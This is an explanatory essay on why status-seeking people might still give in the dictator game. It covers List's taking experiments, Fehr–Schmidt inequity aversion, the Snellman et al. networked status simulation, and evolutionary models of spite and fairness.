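# Why people who care about relative wealth may still give in the dictator game: status-seeking agents and evolutionary accounts of altruism

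## The dictator game and why a wish to be ahead seems to rule out giving

In the dictator game, an experiment in behavioural economics, one player (the dictator) divides a sum of money between themselves and a second player, who cannot bargain, refuse or retaliate. A dictator who wants only money should therefore keep all of it. Most dictators still give something away, and economists, psychologists and biologists disagree about why.

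Many explanations of giving in the dictator game begin with what the dictator wants, such as the other player's good or a fair outcome. A wish to be richer than other people looks like the least promising candidate, because each coin the dictator hands over leaves the dictator with less and the other player with more. A gift therefore sets a status seeker back more than it does someone who cares only about their own money. Most versions of this wish do weigh against giving when the game is played once. But *Status maximization as a source of fairness in a networked dictator game* (Snellman, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation in which players with this wish do give, often a quarter of the sum or more, when they play repeatedly and can drop their partners.

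### The rules and the facts to explain

The dictator divides a sum M by choosing a share x, from 0 to 1, to give to the recipient. The dictator keeps (1 − x)M and the recipient gets xM. The ultimatum game begins with the same division, but the second player may refuse it, in which case neither player gets anything. A low offer may therefore leave the person making it with nothing.

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, traces the first dictator experiment in economics to Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. In 1986 they asked students whether they would split $20 equally with another student or keep $18. The choice was hypothetical, and three-quarters chose the equal split. In 1994 Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran the game with real money and more ways to divide it, and the average gift was about 20% of the sum.

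Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of the hundreds of experiments that followed and found that dictators give about 28% on average. About 36% give nothing, and about 12% give more than half, which Snellman and colleagues call hypergenerosity. They compare the results of their simulation with Engel's figures. Averages in the studies they list range from about 20% to 39%, with the highest in an experiment on politeness. Gifts cluster at nothing and at exactly half, so the 28% average does not describe a typical dictator.

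More recent work finds about the same average as Engel did. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, a meta-analysis of 39 experiments and 7,262 offers, reports an average of 27.5% for the ordinary game. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated Engel's analysis and found it robust, with one important exception. Engel had reported that letting dictators take money as well as give it had no statistically significant effect, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it reduces giving by an economically and statistically significant amount.

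### When dictators may also take

The clearest demonstration is List's experiment with students at the University of Maryland. Every participant received $5, and every dictator received another $5. In the ordinary version, dictators could give away any part of the extra $5, in 50-cent steps. In other versions, List changed the options and, in one of them, where the money came from. Each student took part in only one version.

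| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 17 | $1.33 given |
| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 46 | 16 | $0.33 given |
| Give up to $5, or take up to $5 | 50 | 5 | $2.48 taken |
| As above, but both players had earned their money | 47 | 3 | $1.00 taken |

The groups are small, especially the baseline group, but the fall from 17 givers in 24 to 5 in 50 is too large to put down to chance. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found the same reversal and concluded that giving in the dictator game does not reveal a concern for others that exists independently of the setting. The giving may be an artefact of the experiment, or people may judge an option partly by the other options available.

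List's interpretation is close to Bardsley's second suggestion. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the most selfish option, and the experimenter who has just handed the dictator the money is asking whether they would like to share it. Once taking is possible, a dictator who neither gives nor takes has chosen a middle option and can feel decent about it. List admits that this is speculative, but it fits the version with earned money, in which about two-thirds of dictators moved no money and only 13 of 47 took any.

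Flage's meta-analysis finds that dictators are more generous when they take from the recipient instead of giving. They leave the recipient 35.5% of the stakes, against 27.5% in the ordinary game. This is compatible with List's result because the two designs differ. The taking games in the meta-analysis change whose money it seems to be, whereas List kept the option of giving and added an option that was worse for the recipient. Both results point to the same weakness in the ordinary game, which is that the size of the gift depends on more than who ends up with how much.

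A theory of giving therefore has to explain less than the full 28%, because some of that giving reflects what dictators think is expected of them. Dictators still show some restraint, however. When they could take up to $5, the median dictator took $4.50, although neither a miser nor a status seeker has any reason to leave the last 50 cents.

### Inequity aversion and status seeking in one formula

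The best-known explanation of dictator giving in terms of preferences is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that extends to outcomes in which one is ahead. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave it a simple form in 1999. For two players, a person's utility, meaning how much they like an outcome, is

utility = own payoff − α × (shortfall behind the other) − β × (lead over the other)

Nobody can be both behind and ahead, so only one of the two comparisons applies at a time, and the other counts as zero. The number α measures how much being behind hurts, and β measures how much being ahead hurts. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never negative, so people in their model may be indifferent to being ahead but do not enjoy it.

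Now set M = 1 and let the two players start with equal wealth. As long as the dictator gives no more than half, the dictator is ahead by (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x, and the utility is

(1 − x) − β(1 − 2x) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)x

How much the dictator gives depends on the sign of 2β − 1. If β is above 1/2, utility rises with every cent given until the two shares are equal. Beyond that point the dictator falls behind, and utility becomes (1 − x) − α(2x − 1), which falls as x grows for anyone who does not enjoy being behind. So a dictator with β above 1/2 gives exactly half. If β is below 1/2, utility falls from the first cent, and the dictator gives nothing. At β = 1/2, the dictator is indifferent among all gifts from nothing to half.

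This explains why gifts bunch at nothing and at half, but it doesn't explain other gifts. The median gift in List's ordinary game was $1, a fifth of the sum, which the formula permits only in the borderline case of β = 1/2. Hypergenerosity is harder to explain, because a dictator gives more than half only if α is below −1/2, which would mean a strong taste for being behind. The taking experiments are further evidence against the formula. Someone with β above 1/2 should give List's partner $2.50 whether or not taking is allowed, because $2.50 still makes the two equal and β has not changed. The proportion of givers should therefore stay the same across the versions, apart from sampling error, but it fell from 71% to 10%.

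A status seeker fits into the same formula with one sign reversed. Suppose a person values their own payoff plus their lead over the other player:

utility = own + (own − other)

Being behind by one unit lowers this person's utility by one unit, so α = 1. Being ahead by one unit raises it by one unit, so β = −1. Inequity-averse people and status seekers both dislike being behind, and differ only in how they feel about being ahead. In the dictator game, anyone who gives less than half is ahead.

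With M = 1 and equal starting wealth, the status seeker's utility from giving x is

(1 − x) + [(1 − x) − x] = 2 − 3x

Each cent given away lowers utility by three cents' worth for a giver who values both wealth and being ahead. The giver loses one cent of wealth and two cents of lead, because the recipient also gains a cent. The miser, who cares only about money, loses one cent's worth. The table below gives the utility of three possible gifts to four kinds of dictator.

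| Kind of dictator | β | Gives nothing | Gives 30% | Gives half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Mildly averse to being ahead | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Strongly averse to being ahead | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Status seeker | −1 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

All four get 0.50 from an equal split, because neither player is ahead or behind. They differ in how much they would lose by splitting equally instead of keeping everything, and the status seeker would lose by far the most.

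The result holds even if the dictator does not value wealth and lead equally. If the comparison has weight w, so that utility is own + w(own − other), the dictator's utility becomes (1 + w) − (1 + 2w)x. This falls as x rises for every w of zero or more, so the dictator still keeps everything. Unequal starting wealth only adds a constant to this utility, so it does not change how much utility the dictator loses per unit given. If people who want to be ahead are to give, something outside the single game must compensate them.

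### The same person in the ultimatum game

A second player who can refuse brings out another side of the same preference. *Modelling community formation driven by the status of individual in a society*, by Snellman, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), works through the case. Suppose the proposer offers the status seeker a share a of the sum, with M = 1 and equal starting wealth. Accepting brings a in money and a change of a − (1 − a) in relative standing, so the total is

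a + [a − (1 − a)] = 3a − 1

Refusing leaves both players where they were, which is worth zero, so the status seeker accepts only offers above one third. A miser would take a single cent. A status seeker offered a fifth refuses it to stop the proposer from gaining four times as much.

Snellman and colleagues point out that the smallest offers people usually accept are around 30%, and they treat the agreement as support for their hypothesis. It is weak support, because the one third follows from an assumption. Snellman, Barrio and Kaski (2019) repeat the derivation in *Social structure formation in a network of agents playing a hybrid* and note that other weights on the two terms would give another result. With weight w on the comparison, accepting is worth a + w(2a − 1), and the threshold is

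w / (1 + 2w)

The threshold is zero for someone who does not care about standing, one quarter at w = 1/2, one third at w = 1 and two fifths at w = 2. It approaches one half as w grows. A threshold of 30% would correspond to w = 3/4. Since some value of w fits any threshold below one half, we can use a figure of 30% to estimate how strong the preference is if people have it, but the figure is little evidence of whether they do.

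A more serious problem is that refusals of low offers cannot be used to distinguish a person who dislikes inequality from one who wants to be ahead. An inequity-averse responder who is offered less than half is behind, so the relevant parameter is α, and the same algebra gives a threshold of α / (1 + 2α). This has the same form as the status seeker's threshold because both responders are behind. The dictator game can be used to distinguish the two motives.

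The ultimatum game also shows how a status seeker can give money away without any change in preferences. A proposer who expects to face another status seeker does best to offer just over one third. The proposer's utility, again given by 2 − 3x, is then just under 1, compared with zero if the responder refuses. The same person would keep everything as a dictator, and makes this offer only because the responder can refuse.

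### Rank is not the same as distance

So far "being ahead" has meant distance, the amount by which one person is richer than another. It can also mean rank, a person's place in the order, and someone who cares about rank can give far more without losing their place. Suppose someone with 20 units of wealth compares themselves with two people, who have 8 and 3. After giving 5.9 to the person with 8, the giver has 14.1 and the recipient has 13.9, so the giver is still first. Any gift to that person must be less than 6, half the gap between them, for the giver to stay first. The giver could give the person with 3 even more, nearly 8.5.

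The same gift sharply lowers the utility of someone who cares about distance. Before the gift, their wealth plus their two leads came to 20 + 12 + 17, or 49. After they give 5.9 to the second-richest person, the total is 14.1 + 0.2 + 11.1, or 25.4. Each unit given lowers their utility by four units, compared with three in the two-player game, because they also lose ground to the person who received nothing. If there are k people in the reference group, the people one compares oneself with, each unit given to one of them lowers the giver's utility by k + 2. The agents in the simulation by Snellman and colleagues add up their leads over all their neighbours in this way. The more neighbours such an agent has, the more utility it immediately loses by giving, which makes the generosity in the results even more surprising.

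If both players start with equal wealth, a dictator who cares only about rank is indifferent among all gifts below half, since any of them leaves the dictator richer. Such a dictator could give 49% but has no reason to. If the dictator also likes money even slightly, the gift drops to zero. If the dictator instead has a slight liking for fairness and no interest in money, the gift rises to just under half. Rank cannot explain an equal split, which would leave the players tied, or a hypergenerous gift, which would leave the dictator behind.

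### Payoffs, preferences and reproductive success

The argument so far takes the preference as given and concerns what a person who has it will do in a single encounter. Agent-based models and evolutionary accounts address different questions. In an agent-based model, a researcher writes rules for many simulated individuals, lets them interact repeatedly, and observes the resulting pattern. Such a model can show that certain rules are enough to produce giving, but not that people follow those rules. An evolutionary account concerns which behaviours or preferences would spread through a population, either because those who have them leave more offspring or because others copy them.

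Three quantities are easily confused here. Material payoff is what a player receives. Preference determines how much the player likes the outcome, including its effect on other people. Reproductive success is how many descendants, or imitators in a cultural version, the player leaves compared with everyone else. The status seeker who turns down a fifth of the sum does better by their own preferences, since accepting would have been worth −0.4 and refusing is worth zero. Materially, they end up a fifth of the sum poorer than a miser who took the money. Whether they leave fewer descendants depends on how much the money would have contributed to survival and offspring, and on whether other players learn of the refusal and make better offers next time.

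Selection acts on what people receive and do, not on how satisfied they feel. A preference can therefore explain every choice a person makes and still die out, or seem self-defeating in one encounter but benefit the person over a lifetime. The status model of Snellman and colleagues is agent-based but has no such selection. Its agents have no offspring, and those whose wealth falls to zero stay in the game. Agents only adjust how much they give, continuing in the same direction while their status rises and reversing when it falls. Their preference stays the same even when they become generous.

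## The view that status seeking produces giving

Snellman and colleagues built the status model to examine the "better-than" hypothesis, which holds that people mainly want to be better placed than those around them. They think this one motive may be enough to explain both selfish and generous conduct, which economists usually attribute to different motives. Their reason is that a person who wants standing will sometimes gain more of it by giving money away than by keeping it. On this view, a dictator who shares weighs the money against the damage open selfishness would do to their relationships.

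The better-than hypothesis draws on Alfred Adler, the Austrian psychiatrist who founded individual psychology in the early twentieth century. Adler thought that people strive for superiority and that many psychological problems come from feelings of inferiority. The hypothesis leaves out his belief that people also gain a sense of worth by contributing to others, which he called social interest. Anyone with that motive has a direct reason to give. The agents in the status model don't have it, so if they give, it must be for some other reason.

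### From ranking to money

Snellman and colleagues introduced the hypothesis in an earlier paper on how communities form, in which agents exchange no money. They gave each simulated agent a fixed rank, which they compare to owning a status symbol, and an adjustable opinion about whether high or low rank deserves esteem. An agent's social value depends on its own opinion and those of its neighbours, the agents linked to it. Each agent tries to raise its social value, both in absolute terms and relative to everyone else's.

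Most agents in that model come to favour the ordering that puts them near the top, and they link up with others of similar rank. Some agents, called "contrarians", favour an ordering that counts against them. This lowers their self-esteem, but the esteem they get from neighbours whose opinions happen to suit them more than makes up for the loss. Contrarians made up about 5% of the agents in populations of 50 and about 25% in populations of 500. They are an early example in this research of agents that want only to be ahead and do better by accepting a loss.

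The earlier paper is tentative about the dictator game. Snellman and colleagues write that generosity there is "difficult but not impossible to explain", and they point to reputation and other social goods. They also discuss List's experiment, in which giving fell sharply once dictators could take money. They suggest that a dictator who breaks a norm and gets away with it feels superior to the people who keep it. This ingenious suggestion makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. If people can gain standing both by following a norm and by breaking it, the hypothesis is compatible with giving, taking and almost any other behavior.

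The status model is much more definite than the verbal argument because it defines status only as wealth. An agent gains no esteem from giving and feels no shame about keeping everything. A good relationship can help an agent only through the money that passes between the agents. This definition makes the hypothesis testable, but it also removes much of what made the verbal argument plausible.

### How the model measures status

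An agent's utility is its own wealth plus the sum of its leads over its neighbours:

U_i = v_i + Σ(v_i − v_l)

Here i is the agent, v_i is its accumulated wealth, and v_l is the wealth of a neighbour l. The Σ adds up the differences v_i − v_l for all the agent's neighbours. An agent with 10 units of wealth and two neighbours, who have 7 and 12, has a utility of 10 + 3 − 2, or 11. The agent compares itself only with its neighbours, so the wealth of other agents in the network doesn't affect its status.

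In a follow-up paper, Snellman and colleagues explain that they gave the absolute and relative parts equal weight for simplicity. The equal weights do not make the two parts equally important in practice, because the relative part grows with the number of neighbours. If an agent has k neighbours and everyone else's wealth stays the same, one more unit of wealth raises its utility by k + 1 units: one for the wealth itself and one for each lead. The change in its utility over a round is therefore

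(k + 1) × own gain − sum of the neighbours' gains

The model measures an agent's status against the same neighbours before and after the round, so the agent cannot raise its status by dropping a rich neighbour from the comparison. Its status rises only if it gains money or its neighbours lose some.

### One round of the game

Every linked pair plays the dictator game twice in each round, once with each agent as dictator, with a new sum M to divide each time. An agent offers the same share, x, to all its neighbours, so it cannot reward one and punish another by varying the gift. It can treat them differently only by keeping some ties and cutting others.

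An agent i with k_i neighbours keeps (1 − x_i)M from each of the games in which it is dictator, and receives x_jM from each neighbour j. The model then subtracts the living cost, cM, which is the same for everyone. The agent's new wealth is

v_i + M × [k_i(1 − x_i) + sum of the neighbours' shares − c]

If the result is below zero, the model sets it to zero and the agent plays on.

When two partners give the same share, whether 5% or 50%, each makes exactly M from their pair of games, because each gets back from the other what it gives away. An agent whose partners all give the same share as it does therefore earns M per partner and needs at least c partners to cover its living cost, which means eight when c is 7.5. Snellman and colleagues interpret the living cost as outside pressure that makes the agents depend on one another, and they take the need for eight partners as a sign of considerable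 interdependence.

After the games, each agent updates a running tally for every other agent, recording what that agent has done for its standing. For a linked pair, the new entry in i's tally for j is

(k_i − n + 1)x_jM − j's gain in wealth

where n is the number of neighbours that i and j have in common. The formula follows from the measure of status. A gift from j makes i richer and improves its lead over all of its k_i neighbours, so the gift counts k_i + 1 times. But j has made the same gift to each of the n neighbours they share, and each of those gifts cuts into one of i's leads. Whatever j itself gained in the round also counts against it, because it is one of the agents with whom i compares itself.

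Suppose M = 1, c = 7.5, i and j each have eight neighbours, three of them in common, and everyone gives a quarter. Then j ends the round 0.5 richer, and the entry is 6 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 1. If j alone had given nothing, it would have ended the round 2.5 richer and the entry would have been −2.5, so keeping back a quarter of a unit from i worsens j's entry by 3.5.

This kind of tally is quite different from gratitude. If a neighbour gives nothing but becomes poorer because it cannot meet its living cost, the model records that loss as a benefit to i. A generous neighbour who is becoming rich may have a negative entry.

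In each round, the model is meant to move every tally towards zero by up to γ0, the forgetting rate, so that agents who have stopped dealing with each other can eventually start again. The published formula for this step has the wrong sign in three of its four cases, so code that followed it literally would make most tallies grow. This is probably a printing error, because the paper states the step's purpose clearly and gives an example that works only if tallies shrink. In the example, one agent gives its only partner everything and gets nothing back. Ignoring the living cost, it records −2 against the partner, and a forgetting rate of 2 brings the tally back to zero, so the tie can continue.

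An agent cuts its tie with any neighbour whose tally is below zero and is willing to link with anyone whose tally is zero or more, including strangers, who start at zero. In the follow-up paper, Snellman and colleagues specify that a new tie requires a non-negative tally on both sides, while either agent alone can end an existing one.

To illustrate how severe this can be, Snellman and colleagues use nine agents who are all linked to one another. One keeps everything and the other eight give everything. Snellman and colleagues calculate an entry of −16 against the one that keeps everything, but this ignores the living cost. At c = 7.5, that agent gains 8.5 in the round, so the entry is −8.5. A forgetting rate of 2 is still far too low for the agent to survive. If the tallies started at zero, all eight partners drop it at once, and it has no income for four rounds, until their tallies have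 faded enough for them to take it back. Its living costs use up the gain of 8.5 within the first two of those rounds.

At the end of the round, each agent adjusts its share by trial and error, continuing in the same direction if its status has risen and reversing if it has fallen. The shares start at random. The steps are 0.1 at first and shrink steadily to 0.01 over the first 1,000 rounds. Agents do not predict how their partners will respond to a smaller gift. If an agent's status falls while it is giving less, it starts to give more and continues for as long as its status rises, regardless of what caused the changes in status.

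### What the agents do

Snellman and colleagues wanted to know whether agents of this kind would form any ties, and whether they would give anything to their partners. They ran the model with 100 agents for 10,000 rounds and repeated the simulation 100 times for each setting. Because ties keep breaking and forming again, they averaged the results over the second half of each run instead of using the final state.

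With a living cost of 7.5 and a forgetting rate of 2, the average share is about 0.25, and about 12% of agents are hypergenerous. An agent that gives a quarter to each of eight partners gives away two units per round. By the calculation in the previous section, this immediately lowers its utility by 20 units compared with giving nothing. Yet the agents keep giving for thousands of rounds. In other settings they can be much more generous or give almost nothing, but wanting to be ahead does not rule out giving once the game is part of a continuing relationship.

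The average combines two quite different patterns of behaviour. Some agents form groups in which nearly everyone is linked to everyone else and members give similar shares. Snellman and colleagues call these groups "trade associations". Occasionally, a group separates completely from the rest of the network and its members' shares become identical, which makes it what they call a "cartel". Some cartels last a long time, while others repeatedly break up and re-form.

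Snellman and colleagues see the matching shares as fair exchange and as some indication that the agents appreciate fairness. The exchange is even, but it need not be generous. In a closed group of nine with a living cost of 7.5, each member makes 0.5 per round whatever share they all give. If they all give 10%, each records −0.3 against every other member, and a forgetting rate of 2 erases this. The same is true if they all give nothing. Members of a trade association therefore treat one another equally, but in an ordinary dictator game that would not guarantee the recipient much.

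The rest of the network is more loosely connected. Generous agents have many partners who give less than they do, and these partners have few ties, almost none of them with each other. Snellman and colleagues compare this to the relationship between patrons and clients. The comparison fits the pattern of ties, but these patrons provide only money and get no loyalty or service in return.

The table shows how an agent that wants to be ahead can benefit from being a patron, even though it loses on every exchange. It assumes that patrons give 50% and clients give 15%, with M = 1 and a living cost of 7.5. The shares are close to two of the common values in the simulation, and the numbers of partners are illustrative.

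| | Patron | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Share given | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Number of partners | 16 | 6 |
| Income from each partner | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| Gain per round after living costs | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Entry in the other's tally | +0.60 | +1.95 |

The client earns more than twice as much from each tie, but the patron has so many more ties that it gets richer faster. Both entries are positive, so neither has a reason to leave. The patron keeps the client because even a small gift improves its lead over all 16 of its partners. The client keeps the patron because the gift it receives is just large enough to outweigh the patron's enrichment. With 17 patron-client ties instead of 16, the patron would gain 3.55 per round, and the client's entry for it would fall slightly below zero. The client falls further behind its patrons every round, but it stays because it judges each partner by that partner's contribution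 and not by its own overall position.

The table also suggests why agents in this part of the network avoid triangles, in which two partners of the same agent are also partners of each other. The patrons and clients in the example have no neighbours in common. If they did, part of every gift would strengthen rivals, and the entries would be lower. Snellman and colleagues found the same division in a larger run with 400 agents. Most ties joined agents within a dense group or within the loose network, and relatively few connected the two.

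### How well the output fits human giving

Snellman and colleagues conclude that their results agree with the generosity of human dictators and give some support to the better-than hypothesis. The two main figures are close, with average giving of 28% in Engel's data and 25% in the simulation, and 12% of dictators hypergenerous in both.

However, Snellman and colleagues fitted the model to both figures. They varied the living cost and the forgetting rate (how many units of grievance an agent forgets each round) between 0 and 10, compared the average share and the proportion of hypergenerous agents with Engel's results, and picked a combination that came near to both. With two adjustable parameters and two targets, a good match is much less impressive than it would be if they had set the parameters beforehand. They could not easily have done that because, as they say, the parameters do not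 correspond to anything directly observable.

They say that a more thorough search of the parameters might close the remaining gap between 25% and 28%, and that averages in human studies vary so much that 25% is well within the normal range. This is a reasonable defence of the figure, but it also means the average is easy to match. They could have cited one human study or another to support a model whose agents gave 20% or 35%.

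The model does less well on the distribution of gifts, which is a better test because Snellman and colleagues did not use its full shape to choose the parameters. Their example at the chosen setting has peaks at shares of about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, and only the last has a counterpart in the human data. The example also lacks the large group of people who give nothing, although giving nothing is the most common behaviour in Engel's data and should be the easiest for a theory of selfish motives to reproduce.

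The simulation has no group that gives nothing, and this matters more than the close averages suggest. If 36% of people give nothing and the average over everyone is 28%, then those who give something must give about 44% on average. The simulated agents reach a similar overall average through many small and moderate gifts. A population of 27 patrons and 72 clients like those in the table would give an average of 24.5%, close to the human average, but everyone would give something and most would give 15%.

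The hypergenerous agents also differ from hypergenerous people. In the example distribution, shares extend only to about 0.6, so a hypergenerous agent gives slightly more than half. The proportion of agents giving more than half can match the human figure, but this does not show how far above half people go.

Snellman and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in the peaks. They explain it by saying that giving nothing and giving half have no special meaning for the agents, for whom one half is just a number between 0.49 and 0.51. Giving half plainly does have a special meaning for people. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), an online experiment with 1,195 participants, hypothetical choices were less spread out than choices about a real £1 and clustered around the equal split. A second experiment with 308 participants and £5 showed the same pattern. People seem to recognise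 an equal split as the proper answer, particularly when it costs them nothing, and the status model doesn't include the idea of a proper answer.

A more basic difficulty is that the model's agents play a different game from the one in the experiments. In a standard experiment, the dictator makes one decision about an anonymous stranger, who can never return the favour or end the relationship. In the model, the recipient becomes the dictator in the same round, knows exactly what the other agent gave, and can break off contact afterwards. Snellman and colleagues accept that their setup differs greatly from the usual experiment and say that the model is too simple to reproduce the results exactly. But the model's status seekers give for reasons that are absent from the experiments it is supposed to explain.

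The model may better describe sharing among people who know each other. The economist Laura Schechter and a co-author had people in rural villages play an anonymous dictator game, then versions that revealed the dictator's identity or let the dictator choose the recipient. Fear of sanctions and hope of reciprocity explained an important part of the differences between individuals, and both have some equivalent in the model. Of the motives measured in the experiment, only reciprocity predicted gifts in real life. Yet the villagers already shared a good deal in the anonymous version, where neither incentive could operate. A theory that relies on continuing relationships does not explain this anonymous giving unless people bring habits from those relationships into the experiment. The status model does not include such habits, since its agents never meet a stranger whom they know they will not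 see again.

The simulation therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion. It shows that agents who want to be richer than their neighbours can form lasting ties and give away a substantial share of what they receive. It offers little evidence that people give in laboratory experiments for this reason. Even within the model, the match with Engel's figures would not by itself show that the wish to be ahead causes the giving.

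Snellman and colleagues acknowledge how much they have simplified. They write that status is hard to quantify and that people's estimates of it are partly subjective and change with the circumstances. They propose replacing the forgetting rate with a more detailed social mechanism, such as one in which relationships have their own value and agents compete for them. Agents who competed for goodwill as well as wealth might begin to treat an equal split as special, which could bring the distribution closer to the human one. But they would also have a new reason to give, so it would be harder to tell how much of their generosity came from wanting to be richer than their neighbours.

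## The view that a concern for relative payoff produces spite

Biologists who study relative success have usually expected individuals competing for it to harm each other. An individual that has to do better than others can raise its own payoff or lower theirs, and lowering theirs is sometimes easier. William Hamilton (1970), in *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model*, asked whether an animal would ever accept harm to itself to do greater harm to another, and called such behaviour spite. Selfishness also hurts other animals, but the attacker gains something, such as a territory or a meal.

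On this view, status seekers typically refuse low offers, and the generous agents in the status model are the exception that needs explaining.

### Why harm can pay in a small population

Suppose an individual's success is its own payoff minus the average payoff of the other N − 1 members of its population. An act that costs the individual k and costs one other member h lowers the individual's payoff by k and the others' average by h/(N − 1). Its success changes by

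−k + h/(N − 1)

so the act pays whenever k is below h/(N − 1). A gift of g lowers the giver's payoff by g and raises the others' average by g/(N − 1). The giver's success therefore always falls, by g + g/(N − 1).

| | N = 5 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price worth paying to do 1 unit of harm | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Success lost by giving away 1 unit | 1.25 | 1.01 |

In a population of five, someone who cares only about relative payoff would pay up to 25 cents to destroy a dollar of someone else's money. In a population of a hundred, they would pay only about a cent, and a gift would cost them little more than its face value. In a large population, they therefore behave much like a miser. The agents in the status model also value their own wealth for itself, so they are slightly less willing to pay to harm others. An agent with four neighbours would pay up to 20 cents to destroy a dollar,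 instead of 25.

Subtracting the average makes sense because places in the next generation are often limited. Suppose five animals have ten offspring each, but only five offspring can survive to adulthood. Each parent can expect one survivor. If one parent gives up one of its offspring to destroy six of a rival's, 43 offspring are left. Nine are the attacker's, so it can expect 5 × 9/43, or 1.05, survivors. The victim can expect 0.47. With a hundred parents and a hundred places, the same attack would reduce the attacker's expected survivors to 0.91. In this example, an attack increases the attacker's expected survivors exactly when k is less than h/(N − 1), the condition derived above.

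The attacker does better than the average of the other four but worse than the three bystanders, who have 1.16 expected survivors each. All five were level before the attack, and now the attacker is fourth. Such harm can therefore help someone who cares about how they compare with the average of the others, but hurt someone who cares about rank.

Schaffer (1988) generalized the argument in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. The usual definition assumes an infinite population, in which one individual has no noticeable effect on the average. Schaffer extended it to finite populations and found that a player with a stable strategy acts to lower competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. This tendency is stronger in smaller populations.

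Hamilton's own explanation used relatedness, which measures how much more likely a recipient is than an average member of the population to share the actor's genes. Relatedness is negative if the recipient is less likely than average to share them. The average includes the actor, who is identical to itself, so in a population of N without family structure, everyone else falls slightly below the average and has a relatedness to the actor of −1/(N − 1). *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) shows that this value leads to the same condition for harm as before.

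Territory size was an early test of the idea. Verner suggested in 1977 that animals might defend more land than they need in order to keep others out. Rothstein replied that such a trait would spread very slowly in all but the smallest populations and could never be stable. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* (Knowlton and Parker, 1979) showed that it can be stable, but that there will be little spite in large populations. In the version of the model that Patel and colleagues re-analysed, the stable territory size is 1/(aN), where a is the number of offspring an animal forgoes for each extra unit of land and N is the population size, so doubling the population halves the territory.

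Patel and colleagues object to calling this spite. Hamilton's definition requires the act to leave the actor worse off over its lifetime, but an animal that holds extra land faces less competition for its offspring. The attacker in the example above gave up one offspring as an investment and ended up with more surviving offspring than before. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, make the same point about many supposed cases of spite in nature, such as gulls that kill their neighbours' chicks without eating them. The objection doesn't change the prediction that the animal will harm others, but it does mean that the harm needs no special motive, since an animal that "wanted" only surviving offspring would do the same.

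A small population is not always necessary. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, modelled an infinite population in which individuals meet in pairs and one may take over the other's strategy. If this depends partly on which of the two did better in their encounter, selection favours a high value of

own payoff − α × opponent's payoff

α runs from 0, when only success against the whole population counts, to 1, when only the comparison with the opponent counts. They apply this to the Hawk–Dove game, in which Doves share a resource and Hawks fight for it. If the resource is worth 1 and a fight costs 2, two Hawks who meet lose half a unit each on average. Standard theory predicts a population of half Hawks and half Doves. When α is one third or more, Hawks replace all the Doves, even though everyone then loses on average. The number of rivals in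 the comparison therefore matters more than the size of the population. The status seeker who values wealth and a lead over the opponent equally ranks outcomes as if α were one half.

### How spiteful refusals can lead to fair offers

Spite may still produce something that looks like generosity. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, used a reduced ultimatum game in which the proposer offers either half of the sum or a smaller, unfair share. In their main example, the unfair share is 10%. Responders either accept any offer or refuse unfair ones. Everyone plays both roles, so there are four strategies:

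- Unfair accepters make unfair offers and accept anything.
- Spiteful refusers make unfair offers but refuse them from others.
- Fair accepters offer half and accept anything.
- Fair refusers offer half and refuse unfair offers.

The table shows what the player on the left earns from two games with each type, one in each role.

| | Unfair accepter | Spiteful refuser | Fair accepter | Fair refuser |
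|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair accepter | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Spiteful refuser | 0.9 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Fair accepter | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fair refuser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Strategies that earn more than the average become more common. When players meet at random, spiteful refusers die out, because they never earn more than unfair accepters and sometimes earn less. About 71% of simulated populations end up with only unfair accepters, and the rest end up with a mixture of fair accepters and fair refusers.

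Forber and Smead then added negative assortment, so that players meet unlike types more often than by chance. With probability r, a player meets someone with a different strategy, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Suppose almost everyone is an unfair accepter and a few spiteful refusers appear. The refusers nearly always meet unfair accepters and earn 0.9. The unfair accepters earn 1 from each other, but with probability r they meet a refuser and earn only 0.1, so their average is 1 − 0.9r. The refusers do better once r is above 1/9, because they give up 0.1 to reduce each opponent's payoff by 0.9, and their opponents are mostly unfair accepters.

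Spiteful refusers cannot take over completely, because they earn nothing from each other, while fair accepters earn 0.6 from them and begin to spread. But when most players are fair accepters, refusers have the advantage, because they earn 1.4 from each fair accepter, while fair accepters earn only 1 from each other. The two strategies therefore settle into a stable mixture. Fair offers survive in it because a responder who refused half of the sum would lose as much as the proposer and so would not get ahead.

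The next table gives results from 10,000 simulated populations at each level of assortment.

| r | Only unfair accepters | Both fair types | Spiteful refusers and fair accepters | Fair offers across all populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

Fair offers are most common at moderate assortment. As assortment (r) rises further, the share of spiteful refusers in the mixture grows from about 54% at r = 0.15 to 74% at r = 0.30. Positive assortment, which usually helps altruism to evolve, makes almost no difference in this game.

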